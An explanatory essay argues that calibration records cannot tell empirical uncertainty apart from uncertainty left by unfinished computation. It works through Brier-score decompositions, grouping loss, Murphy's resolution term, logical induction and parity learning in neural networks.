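# Why calibration scores cannot show whether a hedged probability comes from the evidence or from unfinished computation

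## What can make a probability fall between 0 and 1?

A hedged probability is one that lies well away from both 0 and 1. A person or AI system may give one because they lack information, and this is how people usually explain it. They may also have all the information they need but not have finished working out what follows from it. The number can be the same in either case.

A sensible person who has looked nothing up gives a probability of 0.5 to each of these three claims: a fair coin flipped tomorrow will land heads, a card dealt face down from a well-shuffled ordinary pack is red, and the digit in the trillionth decimal place of pi is odd.

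An hour of hard thought would not change the first two answers. The coin has not landed yet. The card already has a colour, but 26 of the 52 cards in a pack are red, and only turning this one over will show which colour it is. More thought can change the answer about pi, because pi's definition fixes every digit and mathematicians have published methods for computing them. A computer that runs one of these methods for long enough will find the digit, and so would a person with enough paper and patience. The probability then changes from 0.5 to 0 or 1, although nobody has learned anything new about the world.

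This section groups the coin and the card together, although philosophers often separate them because the coin seems to involve chance and the card only ignorance. "The world" here means whatever the evidence leaves open, which includes both chance events and missing facts. What is left open depends on the evidence a person has. Suppose a computer program shuffled the pack, and the person at the table has the program's code and the starting number it used to generate the order. The card is still face down and 0.5 may still be the person's best answer, but the doubt is now of the same kind as the doubt about pi, because working through the program by hand would reveal the colour.

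### Calibration

The usual test of a forecaster's probabilities is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives probability *p*, a fraction *p* occur. If Y is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it does not, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | forecast = *p*) = *p*, for every value *p* that the forecaster uses.

The table gives the records of two invented forecasters, each of whom answered 1,000 questions.

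| Stated probability | Questions | Came true for forecaster A | Came true for forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 80 (40%) |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) |

Forecaster A is calibrated. Forecaster B is overconfident, because events that B calls 90% likely happen only 75% of the time. Real records never match the stated probabilities as closely as A's does. If A assigns 0.7 to 200 events, the expected count is 140, but luck alone typically moves it by six or seven in either direction, so a count of 134 would not show that A is miscalibrated.

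Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, so a single forecast of 0.7 cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Half of A's events came true overall, so A could have passed without distinguishing between the questions, by answering 0.5 to all 1,000. The table also does not show what the questions were about, so the 200 answers of 0.5 might concern coins, cards or remote digits of pi.

### The exact posterior

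To separate the two kinds of doubt one needs to know where a probability would end up if the forecaster finished thinking. Bayes' rule supplies that. It starts from a prior, the probability of a hypothesis *h* before some evidence *e* arrives, and returns a posterior, the probability afterwards:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*).

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis on reasoning about uncertainty under practical constraints, gives a medical example. One person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. Before the test, the odds of having the disease are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 999, a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%. The example can be extended with two more tests of the same strength, with the errors of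 all three independent. If both new tests also come up positive, the odds rise to 1,000 to 999, and the probability is almost exactly 0.5.

That 0.5 is an exact posterior, meaning the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a stated prior and a fixed body of evidence once every computation has been carried out. A different prior would give a different exact posterior. The doubt that remains in an exact posterior is empirical uncertainty. For this patient, it is as high as a yes-or-no question allows. A fourth test might reduce it, but redoing the arithmetic will not.

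A second patient might have the same three results but have multiplied in only two of them so far. This patient's answer is 100/1,099, or about 9%, and it differs from 50% because the calculation is unfinished, not because evidence is missing. Logical uncertainty is doubt about what the available evidence already implies, when the computation that would settle it has not been done. A patient who knows that the calculation is unfinished has this kind of doubt about its result. Skipped computation does not always push a forecast towards the middle, since the unfinished calculation here gives a number nearer to 0 than the finished one.

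Under these definitions, the exact posterior is 0.5 for both the coin and the card in the opening questions. For the digit of pi, it is 0 or 1 whatever the prior, so all of the doubt is logical.

Most real questions involve both limited evidence and unfinished computation. Suppose one urn has eight red balls out of ten and another has two red balls out of ten. Someone draws a ball from the first urn if the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and from the second if it is even. Before anyone computes the digit, a reasonable probability of red is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Computing the digit changes the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, and it stays there until somebody looks at the ball.

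Weather forecasts are also uncertain because both information and computing power are limited. According to Neyman, forecasters in the United States rely on only about 1,000 automated surface stations and fewer than 200 Doppler radar towers. Even with perfect, finely detailed data, they would be severely short of the computing power needed to simulate the atmosphere. A 40% chance of rain reflects both limits, but the number doesn't show how much each contributes.

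### Why probability theory assumes that the thinking is finished

Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability of 0.5 for the digit of pi being odd, because it requires degrees of belief to be coherent, meaning consistent with one another. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, a 1983 philosophy paper by Garber, defines a person's probabilities as coherent if no series of bets made in accordance with them would lose in every possible state of the world. Suppose the digit is in fact even. A person who gives 0.5 to "odd" regards fifty cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is odd. The digit is even in every logically possible state of the world, so a person who buys the ticket loses fifty cents in all of them. Coherence therefore seems to require certainty about every logical and mathematical truth, including those that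 nobody has proved. This property is called logical omniscience.

Garber calls it absurd that the standard theory lets a person rationally be ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but not of the least prime number above one million. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, had similarly complained in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

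Garber's main argument is that assuming logical omniscience does harm even in ordinary empirical science, unlike a harmless idealisation such as a frictionless plane. Astronomers had known about a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it, and the fit raised his confidence in the theory. On the standard account it could not have done so because, as the philosopher Clark Glymour had pointed out, evidence already known has probability 1, and conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing. Garber's diagnosis is that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist could not have made that discovery later, having seen the entailment on first writing down the equations.

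### Attempts to make room for unfinished thinking

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "evolving probability", and later "dynamic probability", for a probability that changes through thinking alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of the chance of winning changes during analysis even though no piece moves. Good's terms leave open what rules such a probability should obey. Garber examines a model of this general kind, in which a person who learns that *h* entails *e* sets P(*e* | *h*) to 1 and then restores coherence as best they can. The model gives almost no guidance, since P(*h*) may rise, fall or stay the same. It also fails in the case of Mercury's anomaly, which was already certain before Einstein did the calculation. P(*e* | *h*) was therefore already 1, so P(*h*) does not change under the model.

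Ian Hacking (1967) redefined possibility so that a state of affairs is possible for a person until that person knows it to be false. Coherence then requires only that no set of bets lose in every state that is possible in this sense. Before the computation, both "odd" and "even" are possible, so a person may assign each a probability of 0.5. Later philosophers extended the same idea from betting arguments to arguments about the accuracy of beliefs. Garber is wary of tying coherence to what a person knows about logic because he thinks it preserves little of the mathematics that makes probability theory useful.

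Garber's own proposal is to work with a small language built for the problem at hand. Its basic sentences are the hypotheses, the pieces of evidence and statements of the form "*A* entails *B*", and the theory treats each of them as an unanalysed unit. A possible state of the world is then any assignment of true and false to these units, so coherence no longer forces the entailment statements to 0 or 1. To keep the word "entails" from losing its meaning altogether, Garber adds one condition:

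P(*B* | *A* and "*A* entails *B*") = 1.

Garber proves that this condition does not bring omniscience back. Some probability function satisfies it and still gives every statement that *A* entails *B* a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where *A* is a tautology (a sentence true in virtue of its logical form) and *B* is the negation of one. Learning that a theory entails an old observation is then ordinary conditioning on a new fact, and it can raise the theory's probability.

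Because the entailment statements are unanalysed units, the condition barely constrains their probabilities, and someone who gave 0.03 to a true entailment and someone who gave it 0.5 could be equally coherent. The reasoner must also be certain of every tautology in the small language, and a long tautology can be hard to recognise. Haim Gaifman (2004) relaxed this requirement by defining probabilities over a limited set of sentences, which represents what a reasoner with limited resources can handle, and requiring agreement only with deductions that stay inside that set.

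Declan Smithies is among those who think the standard theory needs no repair. He defends logical omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality, which actual people fall short of. The two sides disagree about whether falling short is a fault. The definition only requires the exact posterior to be the number an omniscient reasoner would give, which both sides can accept.

In computer science, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of reasoners that are smaller than the world they reason about. Such a reasoner might know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, and so have no empirical uncertainty, yet be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a scale, on which each observation removes some of the weights, and logic to a tree that keeps growing from its axioms. They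 worry that nobody knows how to combine the two. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it predicted what was observed, so a reasoner who has not worked out what a hypothesis predicts cannot tell how much its probability should change, which is the Mercury problem in a more general form.

Demski and Garrabrant also give a reason why more time alone will not solve the problem. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If a program starts from a computable assignment and conditions on each theorem as it is proved, its probabilities can fluctuate wildly and never approach sensible estimates. The digit of pi is an easier case, because a known procedure settles it and the only obstacle is the amount of computation. Demski and Garrabrant mention one response, which is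 to protect a reasoner only against bets that are quick to compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea, among others, in its algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

### Probabilities held midway through reasoning

In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, the philosopher Julia Staffel distinguishes transitional credences (degrees of belief), which a person holds while still working out what the evidence supports, from terminal credences, which the person holds once that work is over. In one example, Una, a beginning logic student, has to decide whether a formula is a tautology. It is one, but Una starts at 50%. She moves to 80% after writing out a truth table and to near certainty after a formal proof, without gathering evidence at any stage.

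Staffel compares Una with a detective. In one version of the story, Detective Fletcher carefully reviews the evidence in a murder case and ends up 50% confident that somebody has framed the chief suspect. Further thought will not help, so Fletcher goes back to the scene and finds the missing clue. Fletcher's 50% is terminal, whereas Una's first 50% is transitional, even though the number is the same. Staffel observes that people treat the two differently. They are reluctant to assert or act on a transitional credence unless something such as a deadline forces them to, and if they do report one, they tend to add that they are still thinking. In *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024), Staffel adds that the two kinds of attitude are justified in different ways.

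The distinction between terminal and transitional credences is close to the one between logical and empirical uncertainty, but not identical. A credence is terminal when the reasoner has finished, but it may still be some way from the exact posterior, because the reasoner may have reasoned badly or wrongly believed the work was complete. A transitional credence is also not always recognizable as one. In another version of Una's story, time runs out after the truth table and she writes "tautology" because she is 80% confident, so whoever marks the test sees her answer but not her unfinished reasoning.

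Scientist AI is a proposed system that would answer queries with approximate Bayesian probabilities and take no actions of its own. Its computation would always be limited, so if it returned 0.5, its users could not tell from that number alone whether they needed more evidence or only needed to let it compute for longer.

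## Why do calibration scores come out the same whichever source is at work?

Neither a single forecast of 0.5 nor a record of only forecasts and outcomes, however long, can show whether the doubt came from missing evidence or from unfinished computation. The proof requires little more than the definition of calibration.

### The same record in two worlds

Suppose a quiz has 1,000 cards, each with two numbers. The first, *k*, is 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, with each value on 200 cards. The second, *N*, is a random whole number between 1 and 3 billion.

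In world A, an urn holds 30 balls, *k* of them red, and the question is whether the next ball drawn will be red. *N* is only a serial number. World B has no urn, and the question is whether dividing *N* by 30 leaves a remainder smaller than *k*. In both worlds, a forecaster looks at *k*, ignores *N* and answers *k*/30, which is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

In world A, nobody who has only the card can do better. In world B, the forecaster has skipped a division that would have settled every question. The answers are still calibrated, because the remainders from 0 to 29 are equally common among the numbers up to 3 billion. Exactly 21 in every 30 of those numbers therefore leave a remainder below 21.

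In general, let X be everything on the card, q(X) the forecast, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In world A, Y is random and equals 1 with probability q(X). In world B, Y = g(X), where g is a fixed function that always returns 0 or 1. The only condition on g is that it equals 1 for a fraction *v* of the inputs that receive the forecast *v*.

The cards and the forecaster's rule are the same in both worlds, so the forecast *v* turns up equally often in both. What remains is to find how often Y = 1 when the forecast is *v*. In world A every card in that group has probability *v* of a yes, so the answer is *v*. In world B each card's outcome is already fixed, but a fraction *v* of the group are yeses, so a card picked at random from the group is a yes with probability *v*. In both worlds, therefore,

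P(q(X) = *v*, Y = 1) = P(q(X) = *v*) × *v*,

P(q(X) = *v*, Y = 0) = P(q(X) = *v*) × (1 − *v*).

These two lines fully specify the joint distribution of forecast and outcome, and they are the same for A and B. If the *N*s are independent, the 1,000 forecast-outcome pairs also have the same joint distribution in both worlds.

Anything a tester calculates from the pairs then has the same distribution in both worlds too. That includes the reliability diagram (a plot of observed frequencies against stated probabilities), every measure of calibration error, and every proper score. Two runs of the quiz would differ by luck, but no more between worlds A and B than within one world. To tell the worlds apart, the tester has to go outside the pairs, for example by doing the division or by asking the same card twice to see whether the outcome changes.

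The result holds beyond this quiz. In a survey of recent theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) start from any predictor and define an imaginary world in which its forecasts are the true probabilities. They show that the predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when its pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution in the real world as in the imaginary one. For the forecaster in world B, the imaginary world is world A. The result also covers mixed cases, because the true probabilities within a group can vary in any way that averages to *v*.

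Some statisticians want forecasts judged on these pairs alone. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, follow the statistician Philip Dawid's "prequential principle", under which an evaluator looks only at forecasts and outcomes and ignores how the forecasts were made. Under this principle, a forecaster gets no credit for an impressive method that predicts badly, but the evaluator also cannot learn whether the forecaster finished the computation. Gneiting and Resin note that some purposes, such as studies of fairness, require more than the pairs.

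### How the Brier score divides

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Let p*(X) be the probability that Y = 1 given everything in X. This is the exact posterior for a reasoner whose prior matches the process that produces the questions. In world A, p* equals the forecast, while in world B it is 0 or 1 on every card because *N* determines the remainder.

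For a given X, the outcome is 1 with probability p*, which costs the forecaster (1 − q)², and 0 with probability 1 − p*, which costs q². The expected cost is

p*(1 − q)² + (1 − p*)q² = p*(1 − p*) + (p* − q)².

Averaging over all the questions gives, for a calibrated forecaster,

expected Brier score = E[p*(1 − p*)] + E[(p* − q)²].

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the first term irreducible loss and the second grouping loss. Irreducible loss comes from empirical uncertainty and remains even if the forecaster gives the exact posterior every time. Grouping loss is the extra loss from giving one probability to cases whose exact posteriors differ. If the forecaster is not calibrated, a third term measures the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

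The coin, urn and pi-digit examples show how the terms trade off. In all three, the forecaster answers 0.5 every time. In the urn and pi-digit examples, each question uses a different remote digit, and the batch has as many odd digits as even ones.

| Questions | Exact probability p* | Irreducible loss | Grouping loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
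| Will the ball be red, if a digit of pi selects the urn? | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Is this digit of pi odd? | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the irreducible loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for either urn, and the grouping loss is 0.3² = 0.09 because both exact probabilities are 0.3 away from the forecast. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a similar example with exact probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where the grouping loss is 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both examples.

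The total stays the same because, for a calibrated forecaster, p* averages q within each group. When irreducible loss and grouping loss are added, the squares of p* cancel, leaving q(1 − q). The forecaster's expected Brier score is therefore E[q(1 − q)], which can be calculated from the forecasts alone. For the quiz it is 0.17, which is all irreducible loss in world A and all grouping loss in world B, where someone who did the divisions would score 0.

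Changing to another proper score does not help. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, an answer of 0.5 always scores one bit. The irreducible part of that bit is 1 for the coins, about 0.72 for the urns and 0 for the digits, and the grouping part makes up the rest.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from a classifier with the best possible probabilities or from one with poor ones. They imagine a calibrated model that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. If everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do, the average is 60%, as stated, but the figure is wrong for every patient. Gopalan and Hu make the same observation about nature as a whole, noting that a large squared loss may mean that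 outcomes are inherently random, or that they are deterministic but too complex for the predictors under consideration.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that irreducible loss is irreducible only relative to a given level of information. Turning over a face-down card removes the doubt about its colour, but it does so by adding to X, which gives a new p*. They call grouping loss "information loss" because it can arise when a forecaster compresses a rich input into a single score. In world B, the loss would be 0.17 whether the forecaster failed to read *N* or read it and did not divide. In both cases, more work on the evidence the forecaster already has would remove the loss.

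### Murphy's resolution term

Forecasters have known for decades that calibration is not enough, and they separately measure resolution, which is how well a forecaster tells cases apart. An obvious objection, then, is that someone who skips the computation should show poor resolution.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy set out the standard form of this measure in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities. For each probability q_j, let w_j be the share of questions that receive it, f_j the frequency with which those events occur, and f̄ the overall frequency of events. Then

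Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = Σ w_j (f_j − q_j)²,

resolution = Σ w_j (f_j − f̄)²,

uncertainty = f̄(1 − f̄).

Despite its name, the reliability term is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The terms for the two invented forecasters from the table in the first section are as follows.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
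|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (calibrated) | 0 | 0.080 | 0.250 | 0.170 |
| B (overconfident) | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0.234 |

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the reliability and resolution terms are differences between Brier scores. Replacing each of forecaster B's probabilities with the frequency observed when B gave it, so that 0.9 became 0.75, for example, would improve the score from 0.234 to 0.221. That improvement of 0.013 is the reliability term. Always answering 0.5, the overall frequency, would score 0.25, and the resolution is the difference between 0.25 and 0.221. Replacing the probabilities with observed frequencies does not change the resolution. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, likewise say that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

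The reply is right about comparisons. In world B, the forecaster who ignored *N* has a resolution of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.17. A second forecaster who did the divisions would have a resolution of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0. A proper score ranks the two correctly and gives forecasters a reason to compute.

But the forecaster who ignores *N* also has a resolution of 0.08 in world A, where nobody can get more than that from the cards. The highest resolution that the evidence allows is the variance of p*, and for a calibrated forecaster

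variance of p* = resolution + grouping loss.

In world A this equation is 0.08 = 0.08 + 0, and in world B it is 0.25 = 0.08 + 0.17. The tester can calculate only the resolution from the record, which is 0.08 in both worlds, and so cannot tell whether that is everything there was to find or less than a third of it.

Murphy's third term doesn't distinguish the two sources either, despite its name and its description in the 1973 abstract as a measure of the uncertainty inherent in the events. It depends only on how common the events are, so it equals 0.25 in both worlds, even though the evidence in world B leaves nothing uncertain.

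### Ranking forecasters by refinement

Resolution is a single number, and its size depends on which proper score one uses. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a comparison that avoids this dependence. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if somebody could imitate the second by taking the first one's forecasts and randomly altering them, with no other information. Let ν₁(x) and ν₂(y) be how often the two forecasters give the probabilities x and y, and let h(y | x) be the chance of replacing x with y. The definition requires some h for which

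Σₓ h(y | x) ν₁(x) = ν₂(y) and Σₓ h(y | x) x ν₁(x) = y ν₂(y), for every y.

The first equation makes each probability appear as often in the altered forecasts as in the second forecaster's, and the second equation keeps the altered forecasts calibrated. The ordering runs from the forecaster who gives the overall frequency every time, at the bottom, to the one who forecasts only 0 or 1 and is always right, at the top.

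Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends both ideas to questions with several possible answers. He derives the three-term decomposition for every strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true probability optimises. He also shows that a more refined forecaster, one who can imitate another in this way, has at least as much resolution as the other under every such score.

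For many pairs of forecasters, however, which one is better depends on the score used. For example, one forecaster answers 0.2 or 0.8, equally often, while another gives the correct 0 or 1 on 30% of the questions and 0.5 on the rest. Both are calibrated, half the events occur, and neither forecaster can imitate the other. The first has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.175, but the second has the better log score, 0.70 bits against 0.72.

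Even where the ordering applies, it compares forecasters with one another, not with what the evidence allows. The forecaster who answers *k*/30 ranks the same in both worlds. A forecaster in world B can reach the top by doing the division, with no further evidence, while one in world A would have to know in advance which ball comes out.

### Estimating grouping loss from below

If a second forecaster with the same evidence has more resolution, the first must have left some of that evidence unused. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this idea to develop a method for estimating grouping loss.

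They start with all the cases to which a model gives roughly the same confidence. They then use a decision tree to split those cases into regions by their features, choosing splits that help separate cases where the event occurred from cases where it didn't. If the model's confidence is 0.7 and events occur 60% of the time in one half of the cases and 80% in the other, the model has given the same confidence to groups with different event rates. The squared difference between 0.7 and the event rate is 0.01 in each half, so the grouping loss in this set is at least 0.01.

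The set contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the Brier score, which leaves 0.20 unexplained. Some of that may be irreducible, and some may be grouping loss from differences inside the two regions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the full grouping loss is the sum of an explained part, between regions, and a residual part, within them. Estimating the residual would require p*, but the residual cannot be negative, so the explained part is a lower bound on the full grouping loss.

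Chance differences between small regions look like grouping loss, and so do differences created by putting slightly different confidences in one bin, so the researchers subtract an estimate of each effect. They also build the tree on one part of the data and measure the frequencies on another. In simulations where they knew p*, a fine enough partition brought the bound close to the true grouping loss.

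They then tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the classifiers showed substantial grouping loss, and recalibrating them did not remove it. One recalibrated network, ConvNeXt, was strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The language model BART, which had to judge whether a topic label fitted a question, showed detectable grouping loss on five topics that were new to it but not on the five it had trained on. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the study of grouping loss to language models that generate text.

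The positive findings are solid evidence that these models could have done more with their inputs. The negative findings are much weaker evidence, because a low estimate may only mean that the tree found no useful split. In World B, for example, a tree that splits the cards by the size of *N* finds almost the same frequency of yeses in every range, because every long stretch of whole numbers contains all the remainders about equally often. To find the pattern, it would need ranges shorter than 30, and with 1,000 cards spread over 3 billion numbers, nearly all of those ranges would be empty. The estimate would be about zero, although the true grouping loss is 0.17. The method is therefore best at detecting differences that are easy to see in the features, but an unfinished computation may concern a difference that only the computation would reveal.

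Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that certifying a model as free of grouping loss would require an upper bound on that loss, which is still missing. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) also call the loss hard to bound from above. They contrast a predictor that assigns 50% to a coin it has correctly identified as fair with one that assigns 50% because it cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. They note that with one outcome per input, measuring how far a model is from the true probabilities is in general impossible without assumptions about those probabilities. Their method collects two outcomes for each input.

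When no input occurs twice, this limit arises because some fixed function always fits the outcomes, even if that function is just a list of the inputs and their outcomes. The data can never rule out that such a function produced the outcomes, and if one did, a calibrated forecaster's entire score is grouping loss. Only an assumption about the function, such as that similar inputs have similar probabilities, can lower the upper bound, and remainders do not satisfy that assumption.

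The people who developed these measures knew this. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, credits Murphy and Robert Winkler with observing in 1977 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have grouping loss. Kull and Flach advised training a new model to reduce grouping loss.

### When the forecaster is slightly miscalibrated

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so we can ask instead how far a forecaster is from perfect calibration. Gopalan and Hu measure this as the average amount by which the forecasts would have to change to match the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. They construct an example in which the record does not determine this distance, even though the distance concerns calibration and not computation.

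In one version of their example, a predictor outputs 0.375 half the time and 0.625 the other half, and the event occurs exactly half the time after each forecast. Suppose first that there are only two possible inputs, one for each forecast, and the event's exact probability is 0.5 for both. The only calibrated predictor then always outputs 0.5. Every forecast has to move by 0.125 to match it, so the distance is 0.125.

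Now suppose that there are four possible inputs, as follows.

| Input | How often it occurs | Exact probability | Original forecast | Calibrated alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 40% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 01 | 10% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 40% | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Events still occur half the time after each of the original forecasts. After a forecast of 0.375, for example, the frequency is (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 1)/0.5 = 0.5. The pairs of forecast and outcome therefore have the same distribution as before. But changing the forecasts on only the two rare inputs now makes the predictor perfectly calibrated. Those inputs come up 20% of the time and their forecasts move by 0.125, so the distance is at most 0.025, a fifth of what it was with two inputs.

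This uncertainty has a limit. Gopalan and Hu prove that the largest distance compatible with a given distribution of pairs is at most four times the square root of the smallest, so pairs compatible with a very small distance rule out a large one. The pairs put no comparable limit on how a calibrated forecaster's score is divided, and the grouping loss can be anything from zero to the whole score.

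## How can a forecaster be calibrated without doing the computation?

In world B, the forecaster was given the rule of answering *k*/30, which happened to match the share of yeses among the cards. Training on a proper score tends to produce such rules without anyone supplying them, because a forecaster that has not computed something scores best by answering with the share of yeses among the cases it cannot tell apart.

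### Averaging over what the network has not computed

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Training runs it on questions with known outcomes and keeps changing the settings to lower a loss, usually the log score. The trained network computes some features of each question and misses others. Let φ(X) be everything it computes from the input X. Two inputs with the same φ(X) get the same forecast, so all that training can adjust is the number *c* that the whole group receives. If the event occurs in a fraction *m* of the group, every proper score has its best expected value at *c* = *m*. The best forecast is therefore the average outcome in the group, which equals the average of the exact posteriors:

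P(Y = 1 | φ(X)) = E[p*(X) | φ(X)].

A forecaster that gives every group its average is calibrated, however coarse the groups are. Johnson and colleagues define a predictor as calibrated if the inputs can be sorted into groups so that each forecast is the average true probability in its group, and they prove that this is equivalent to the usual definition. For example, a network trained in world B that picked up *k* but never learned to divide *N* by 30 would answer *k*/30.

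Training rarely reaches the lowest possible loss, but calibration requires much less. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as changing every 0.7 to 0.6, would improve its expected score. For the Brier score, the most that relabelling can gain is Murphy's reliability term, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster.

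They also prove a version for forecasters that are only nearly calibrated, using gradual relabellings and a smoothed measure of calibration error. The most that such a relabelling can improve the Brier score is between the square of that error and twice the error. For instance, if relabelling could improve the score by no more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

Relabelling uses only the forecast, not the question. A few extra layers in a network can do it, so Błasiok and colleagues informally suggest that a well-trained deep network will already have made any such gain. Removing grouping loss, however, requires a new feature of the input, which may be very hard to compute. I think this difference mostly explains why a forecaster can become calibrated long before it becomes accurate.

 

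Training a model on a proper score does not guarantee calibration if the model cannot remap its own outputs to other probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single input number. The number is spread evenly between −3 and 1 when the event does not occur, and between −1 and 3 when it does. The exact probability of the event is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, which can fit only one S-shaped curve to these data, is badly miscalibrated. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve gets a better log score.

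### The parity of a string of bits

Parity is the standard example of a feature that is useless until it has been fully computed. A string of 0s and 1s has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose a network has to give the probability that a random 50-bit string is odd, but can read only the first 49 bits. Any 49 bits can be completed to one odd string and one even string, which are equally likely, so training drives every forecast to 0.5. The network is then calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, all of it grouping loss, which is the same score it would get without reading any bits.

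Partial work does help if the bits are biased. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, the chance that *m* unread bits contain an odd number of 1s is (1 − 0.8^m)/2, which is 0.49 for twenty bits, 0.34 for five and 0.10 for one. A network that has found an even number of 1s so far would be calibrated at every stage if it gave these values as its probability of odd parity. Unfinished computation can therefore produce calibrated forecasts at many different probabilities, not only 0.5.

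Real networks can read the whole string and still fail to compute its parity. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples wrote out the running parity bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the models' most likely response was still a bare answer, which was right about half the time. The researchers measured accuracy, not stated probabilities, but a network that can do no better than guess minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability of 0.5.

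The models were large enough, since even a shallow transformer can represent parity, but they had too few examples to learn it. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) connects the difficulty to parity's sensitivity. Changing any single bit changes the answer, and transformers learn such functions poorly. Multiplication is also highly sensitive. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), the bound on the error in learning parity grows exponentially with the length of the string if the network answers at once, but only linearly if it writes out intermediate steps.

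### What logical induction proves about the digits of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised reasoner. Their algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. Roughly, they require that no fast program can make unlimited profits by trading in this market while risking only a limited amount.

A reasoner may have to set prices for a sequence of statements, each saying that a certain remote digit of pi is a 7, long before it could compute the digits. By the theorem, if the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency *p*, these early prices converge to *p*, which is 10% for digits of pi. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and pay out only 10 cents on average, so the profits would grow without limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*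 (2017) makes the general argument that any fast method of spotting a pattern can also be used to exploit prices that don't reflect it.

For a sequence to be pseudorandom here, the share of true statements must settle at *p* in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that a fast method with access to the prices could pick out. If 15% of the even-numbered statements were true and 5% of the odd-numbered ones, the sequence would not qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the remote digits of pi meet this condition, but do not prove it.

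The theorem also concerns only the long run and gives no useful bound on how soon the prices approach 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. The theorem does not cover a trained network, which has learned from finite data and may miss patterns that a fast program could find. The idealised reasoner keeps computing, so its price for each digit eventually moves to 0 or 1, whereas a network with fixed settings that answers at once will keep giving 10%.

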